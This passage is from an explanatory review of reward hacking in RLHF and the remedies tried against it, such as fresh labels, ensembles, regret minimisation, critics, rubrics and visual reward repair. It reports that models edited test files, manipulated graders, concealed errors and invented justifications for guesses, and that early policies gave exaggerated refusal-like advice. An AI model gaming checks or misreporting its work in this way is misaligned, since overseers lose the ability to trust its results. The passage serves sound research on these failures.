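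A stronger test would combine the two OpenAI studies. Researchers could give each model, the trait-trained one and its baseline, opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards in separate runs, then compare the two models' grader gaps. If the gap were smaller after trait training, the model would have become less dependent on its grader. If it were the same size, the model might only have learned that graders reward these traits.

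## Trials of ways to keep the target in place

Improving a grader changes what training rewards, but it can't show whether a model is reward-seeking. Researchers have tried to fix different steps between the intended objective and the policy, and fixing one step often does nothing for the others. For example, new labels help when a reward model has to score unfamiliar outputs, but not when raters can't see the mistake. The KL penalty only limits how far training on a bad reward can move the policy from its starting model.

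### Fresh labels on the current model's outputs

Reward models tend to be least reliable on the responses they score highest, because few of their training comparisons involve responses that good. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to fix this with "iterated online RLHF". They trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its responses. Then they mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained a new reward model and a new policy, and repeated the process roughly every week. RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, so the team deployed several saved versions at once to keep crowdworkers from comparing near-duplicates.

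Later policies also had more data and better settings, which could have explained their improvement. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons all came from early models, while the second's were split equally among early models, best-of-n and online policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the choice of responses to label matters as well as the number of labels. This result comes from a single pair of runs tested only on helpfulness, though it does rest on human judgments.

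The crowdworkers' ratings still didn't match the reward model's predictions, and the labels were becoming harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74 percent of comparisons between early models' responses, 70 percent of those between best-of-n responses and 67 percent of those between online policies' responses.

New labels can't fix the training target if crowdworkers are asked the wrong question. For their harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers provoke the model and pick the *more* harmful of two replies. Many early policies then answered any remotely sensitive message with the same exaggerated advice, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. The policy could learn from the labels what to avoid, but it saw few examples of an excellent reply to a harmful request, and a flat refusal was probably enough for a very good score.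 The team partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best reply in future.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" model as a simulated judge. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and a much smaller proxy reward model learned from the labels. After one round, policies that had moved more than about 200 nats from the reference policy received negative scores from the gold model. After four rounds, policies at that distance still scored above zero if each round restarted from the reference policy.

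This was true even when the proxy learned only from the latest 1,000 instructions. That proxy had no more data than the first one, so fresh labels must have helped. Pooling the labels from every round worked better still, but by the fourth round it also used four times as much data. Gains shrank each round and mostly levelled off after the third. Some overoptimisation remained in every version.

Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. They overoptimised in the second round and did not recover, with average gold scores at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the responses, which leaves reinforcement learning little to select from. A developer who replaces a faulty reward model may therefore also need to discard the policy trained on it.

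Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* paper (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before the public launch, human judges preferred each new version to the previous one in 50.2 to 52.5 percent of comparisons. The reward model had predicted 53.6 to 57.6 percent, so it overestimated the gain every time.

Such small gains can add up. Against GPT-4o, the win rate rose from 37.4 percent for the third version to 46.2 percent for the seventh. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that is a gain of 0.36 over four rounds, or 0.09 per round. A version that is 0.09 better than its predecessor should beat it 52.3 percent of the time, which is within the range that people reported.

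After launch, the round that produced the twelfth version went wrong. The reward model predicted that this version would beat the previous one 70.7 percent of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7 percent of the time on internal ones. In a week-long A/B test, the breadth of users' engagement hardly changed and its depth fell by 2.9 percent. The model also used far too many emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a predicted win rate above 65 percent, or a wide gap between the two predictions, as a sign of overoptimisation.

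This rule stops the policy from exploiting the reward model, but it doesn't test whether engagement is the right goal. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, with depth rising by up to 19.4 percent. The sycophantic GPT-4o update had also looked good in A/B tests.

### When retraining keeps the error

New comparisons can correct a bias only if one response shows more of it than the other. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested iterated RLHF on preference data in which the chosen response often had an unwanted bias and the rejected one did not. In each round, GPT-4.1 ranked new responses from the best policy so far, and the researchers retrained the initial model with the updated reward model. The bias grew as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. Its growth slowed in the fourth, and retraining largely suppressed it only in the fifth.

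By then almost all the new responses were biased, so most new pairs contained two biased responses and gave the reward model no training signal for or against the bias. The fifth policy's win rate also rose more slowly. Pairing biased responses with unbiased ones would have been more informative if the rater recognised the bias as a fault.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study another problem with the loop. The policy's responses become training data for the next reward model, so a change in the policy also changes its future grader. Standard training ignores this. If a developer takes it into account, the quantity to maximise becomes

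effective reward = proxy reward + effect of the response on future rewards

For a reward model that learns true values by minimising squared error, a simplified version of the second term is

−(proxy reward − true reward) × sensitivity

Sensitivity measures how much training on a response changes that response's score. It is never negative, so the term penalises overrated responses and favours underrated ones. The true reward is unknown, but if a response's score fell when the reward model was last retrained, the earlier score was probably too high. Gauthier and colleagues therefore add a multiple of the latest change in score to the proxy reward.

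They tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with a language model supplying the labels. Another language model compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA. The corrected policy won 242 comparisons against the standard one, lost 201 and tied 374. A second version won 440 and lost 256, but it queried the simulated judge whenever it chose a response, which would defeat the purpose of a reward model.

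The reward model in this test could adjust only its final layer. In their smaller experiments, Gauthier and colleagues found that the loop was especially likely to fail when the reward model was too simple to represent the true objective, and that a larger one could help substantially. The correction may therefore matter less for developers with large reward models.

### Caution about uncertain scores

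A developer can also try to identify scores that are mostly guesswork, for example by training several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Where the data leave a score undetermined, their scores will tend to differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the models' scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

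Suppose four of five models score response X at 1, while the fifth mistakenly scores it at 11. All five score response Y at 2.

| Way of combining the scores | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 2 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 2 |
| Average minus half the variance | −5 | 2 |

Averaging selects X because of one faulty model's score, while the other two methods select Y. If all five models had scored X at 11, all three methods would select X.

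Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, averaging led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious methods did not. The ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 75 percent higher than a single reward model's, or 30 percent higher when no labels were flipped.

Under PPO, cautious optimisation against an ensemble of reward models reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold reward. The ensemble therefore helped partly because it allowed the policy to move further from the reference.

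**Errors that the whole ensemble shares.** Suppose each reward model's error is the sum of a shared part with variance s² and an independent part with variance u². The average of k models then has an error variance of

s² + u²/k

If the shared error variance s² and the unshared error variance u² are both 0.5, averaging five models reduces the total error variance from 1 to 0.6, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the optimal policy for the members' average reward. This prevents reward hacking if the average is correct, but if the members share a bias, the policy approaches one that is optimal for the biased reward.

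Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and that both beat a single model. But even the more varied ensembles left several kinds of reward hacking in place, because all their members made similar errors. For example, the four newer reward models that Fein and colleagues audited all favoured confident wording, so an ensemble of them would have done little to reveal that bias.

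The reward models in an ensemble are likely to share errors because they learn from the same labels. If raters overlook a false claim, all the models can learn not to penalize it. Disagreement among the models can indicate uncertainty about what a rater would choose, but not whether the rater would be right.

### Preparing for the worst case

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use one reward model and assume that its errors on a prompt add up to at most δ. They look for the policy with the smallest worst-case *regret*, the most it could lose compared with the best policy for the true rewards. Most earlier robust methods instead maximise the lowest reward the policy could receive.

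The difference is easy to see with two responses. Suppose the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, δ is 2, and the policy gives A with probability p. The lowest possible reward comes from taking 2 points off whichever response is more common, which leaves

p − 2 × max(p, 1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.5, so the earlier approach ignores the reward model's preference for A.

For regret, there are two cases to consider. If A's true value is 3, the policy loses 3(1 − p) by sometimes giving B. If B's true value is 2, it loses p by sometimes giving A. The larger of these losses is smallest when they are equal:

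3(1 − p) = p, so p = 0.75

The policy then gives A three-quarters of the time. If the errors add up to at most 2, it falls at most 0.75 points short of the best response, while an even split could fall 1.5 points short and always choosing A could fall 1 point short. Wang, Liu and Blanchet also proved that if the reward model ranks every response correctly but gets the gaps wrong, minimising regret earns at least as much true reward as maximising the lowest reward.

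A language model has too many possible responses for an exact solution, so the practical algorithm samples responses and adds a bonus to their proxy rewards. It also allows for larger errors as the policy moves away from the reference. The guarantee for the exact solution therefore applies only loosely to the trained model.

The test used a policy with 0.5 billion parameters and a separate, larger reward model as the gold judge. The figures are improvements over the initial policy, averaged over five runs, at the point where each method's gold reward peaked.

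| Method | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO, a relative of PPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Ensemble, average minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Minimising regret gave the best result, but the improvement was still much larger when measured by the proxy than by the gold model. The researchers also used the stronger reward model to estimate the initial error allowance and tune the settings. A developer would need human judgements for this, and the guarantee does not hold if the allowance is too small.

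Both ensembles did worse than ordinary PPO here, although Coste and colleagues found that cautious ensembles matched or beat single reward models. The two studies used different models and measured success differently. This one compared each method at its peak, as if the developer had stopped training at the ideal moment. Coste and colleagues compared policies after a fixed amount of training, when a policy trained on one reward model might already have declined. Caution is more useful to a developer who can't tell when a policy has peaked.

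### Better-informed raters

Ensembles and robust training can't help when people themselves prefer the worse response. Raters then need better information, like the white lines that OpenAI's researchers added to the robot-hand scene.

For text, a second AI can act as a critic by pointing out possible errors and where to look. In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Both methods assume that checking a specific objection is easier than finding it. For example, a rater with no time to read a long story can still search it for a quotation that a critic says was made up.

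Whether such help works has to be measured against an answer key, with and without the help. Approval is no substitute, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more answers after training while judging them less accurately. Counting only the errors that raters catch can also mislead. Suppose half of all answers are correct:

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Rater's accuracy |
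|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| A critic that objects to everything | 50% | 20% | 65% |
| A critic that objects to real errors | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Both critics raise the share of wrong answers the rater rejects from 50 to 80 percent, but only the second makes the rater more accurate. The first just makes the rater more suspicious, which can backfire, as in Lang and colleagues' example of the unwanted logs.

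A critic can also fail in the same way as the policy. If developers train it on raters' approval, the training rewards objections that sound convincing, even if they are wrong. If it starts from the same base model as the policy, it may miss the same errors, as ensemble members do. Debate has a related weakness, because the more persuasive side may be wrong.

### Replacing the raters

Developers can also take people out of the labelling step, for example by giving a language model written principles and having it choose the response that follows them better. This makes labels cheap and consistent. People still decide what the principles say and which takes priority in a conflict, and human judgement shaped the text the model learned from.

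In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that the training target then becomes one model's approximation of human values, with that model's blind spots. For example, supportive judges in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment made a model endorse more false claims, and Raychev and colleagues' gold model missed a policy's repetitive openings.

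A *rubric* divides a standard into separate items, each worth a set number of points. A rubric for a medical answer might give 3 points for recommending urgent care and 1 for asking about current medicines, and subtract 2 for an invented dose. An AI grader marks each item, and the total becomes the reward. People choose the items and their weights, or choose the model that writes them. The medical rubric wouldn't penalise an answer that overlooked the patient's allergy, because no item mentions it.

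Jagadeesh and colleagues' trait training is a promising trial of written criteria, but graders that follow rubrics are still vulnerable to attack. The survey associates such graders with policies that manipulate the judge, follow instructions selectively or conceal errors.

Verifiable rewards can replace both the rater and the learned reward model with a program, such as a set of unit tests. This removes the rater's noisy labels and the reward model's uncertain extrapolation. People still choose the tasks and decide what the program checks, so the reward still depends on how good that check is. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, rewarding models for true correctness made them more accurate, but rewarding them for passing only the two easiest tests barely improved accuracy.

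Models have also tampered with the checks themselves. Redwood Research's models, for example, learned to edit test files. Even a secure check may examine only part of the work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that rewarding only the final answer gives a lucky guess as much credit as sound reasoning, so a model may learn to guess and then invent a justification.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

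These ideas can also be tested outside language, in robotics. Some developers now train robots with visual reward models, which use camera images and an instruction to estimate how well the robot did. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found that such training can make a robot more successful but also more likely to act on the wrong object.

In one trial, a simulated robot was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and was trained against a reward model called Robometer. The simulator recorded which drawer had moved, so the results didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

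| Training reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer with corrected images | +14.1 points | +1.9 points |

The usual checks would not have revealed the problem. The success rate had risen, and in the robot's attempts before training, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. But most of those failures were attempts that achieved little. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 percent of the time.

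Shapira and colleagues' condition for sycophancy under light optimisation explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both increased, because each had an above-average reward. Before training, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Training could therefore increase both outcomes by replacing low-scoring attempts.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a similar cube. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the average scores of those two outcomes to predict, before training, which of three arrangements would go wrong. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in the arrangement they predicted would go wrong and fell from 18 percent to zero in the other two.

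**A check before training.** This reasoning gives developers a test they can run before training. They collect attempts by the initial policy, label each attempt by its kind of outcome, and compare the average score of the unwanted outcome with that of the attempts it would replace. The test correctly predicted the direction in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, while a single training run took 5,040.

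A developer could do the same for a chatbot by labelling the reference policy's responses for a known fault, such as agreeing with a false claim. The test can't find a fault that nobody has thought to label.

**Correcting what the reward model sees.** Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward without collecting labels. After each attempt, they used the simulator to return every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, then re-rendered the images for Robometer to score. Opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. In the stacking task, wrong-cube stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. Re-rendering the images without moving anything back didn't help, so the benefit came from returning the objects to their starting positions.

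The result also held on a physical robot, which ran the policies without further training. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent of trials with the Robometer policies and in 10.8 percent with the policies trained on corrected images. Success rates were about the same, at 17.5 and 18.3 percent. The repair depends on a simulator that can undo one part of an outcome and leave the rest unchanged, and there is no obvious equivalent for an essay or a conversation with a user.

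### Remedies and the links they repair

| Remedy | Link it repairs | Who or what judged the results | Simulated judges only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels | From labels to reward model, as the policy changes | Crowdworkers, Meta's judges and users, gold models | No |
| Correcting for the effect on retraining | From reward model to policy, over several rounds | A language model | **Yes** |
| Cautious ensembles | From reward model to policy | Other reward models | **Yes** |
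| Minimising worst-case regret | From reward model to policy | A larger reward model | **Yes** |
| Showing raters more | From intention to judgement | OpenAI's researchers, in one robot demonstration | No |
| AI feedback from principles | From judgement to label | Language models | **Yes** |
| Rubrics | From intention to label | Mostly automated evaluations | **Probably** |
| Verifiable rewards | From judgement to reward, where a program can check the result | Answer keys, simulator records and human evaluators | No |
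| Correcting a reward model's images | From outcome to reward | Simulator records and trials on a physical robot | No |
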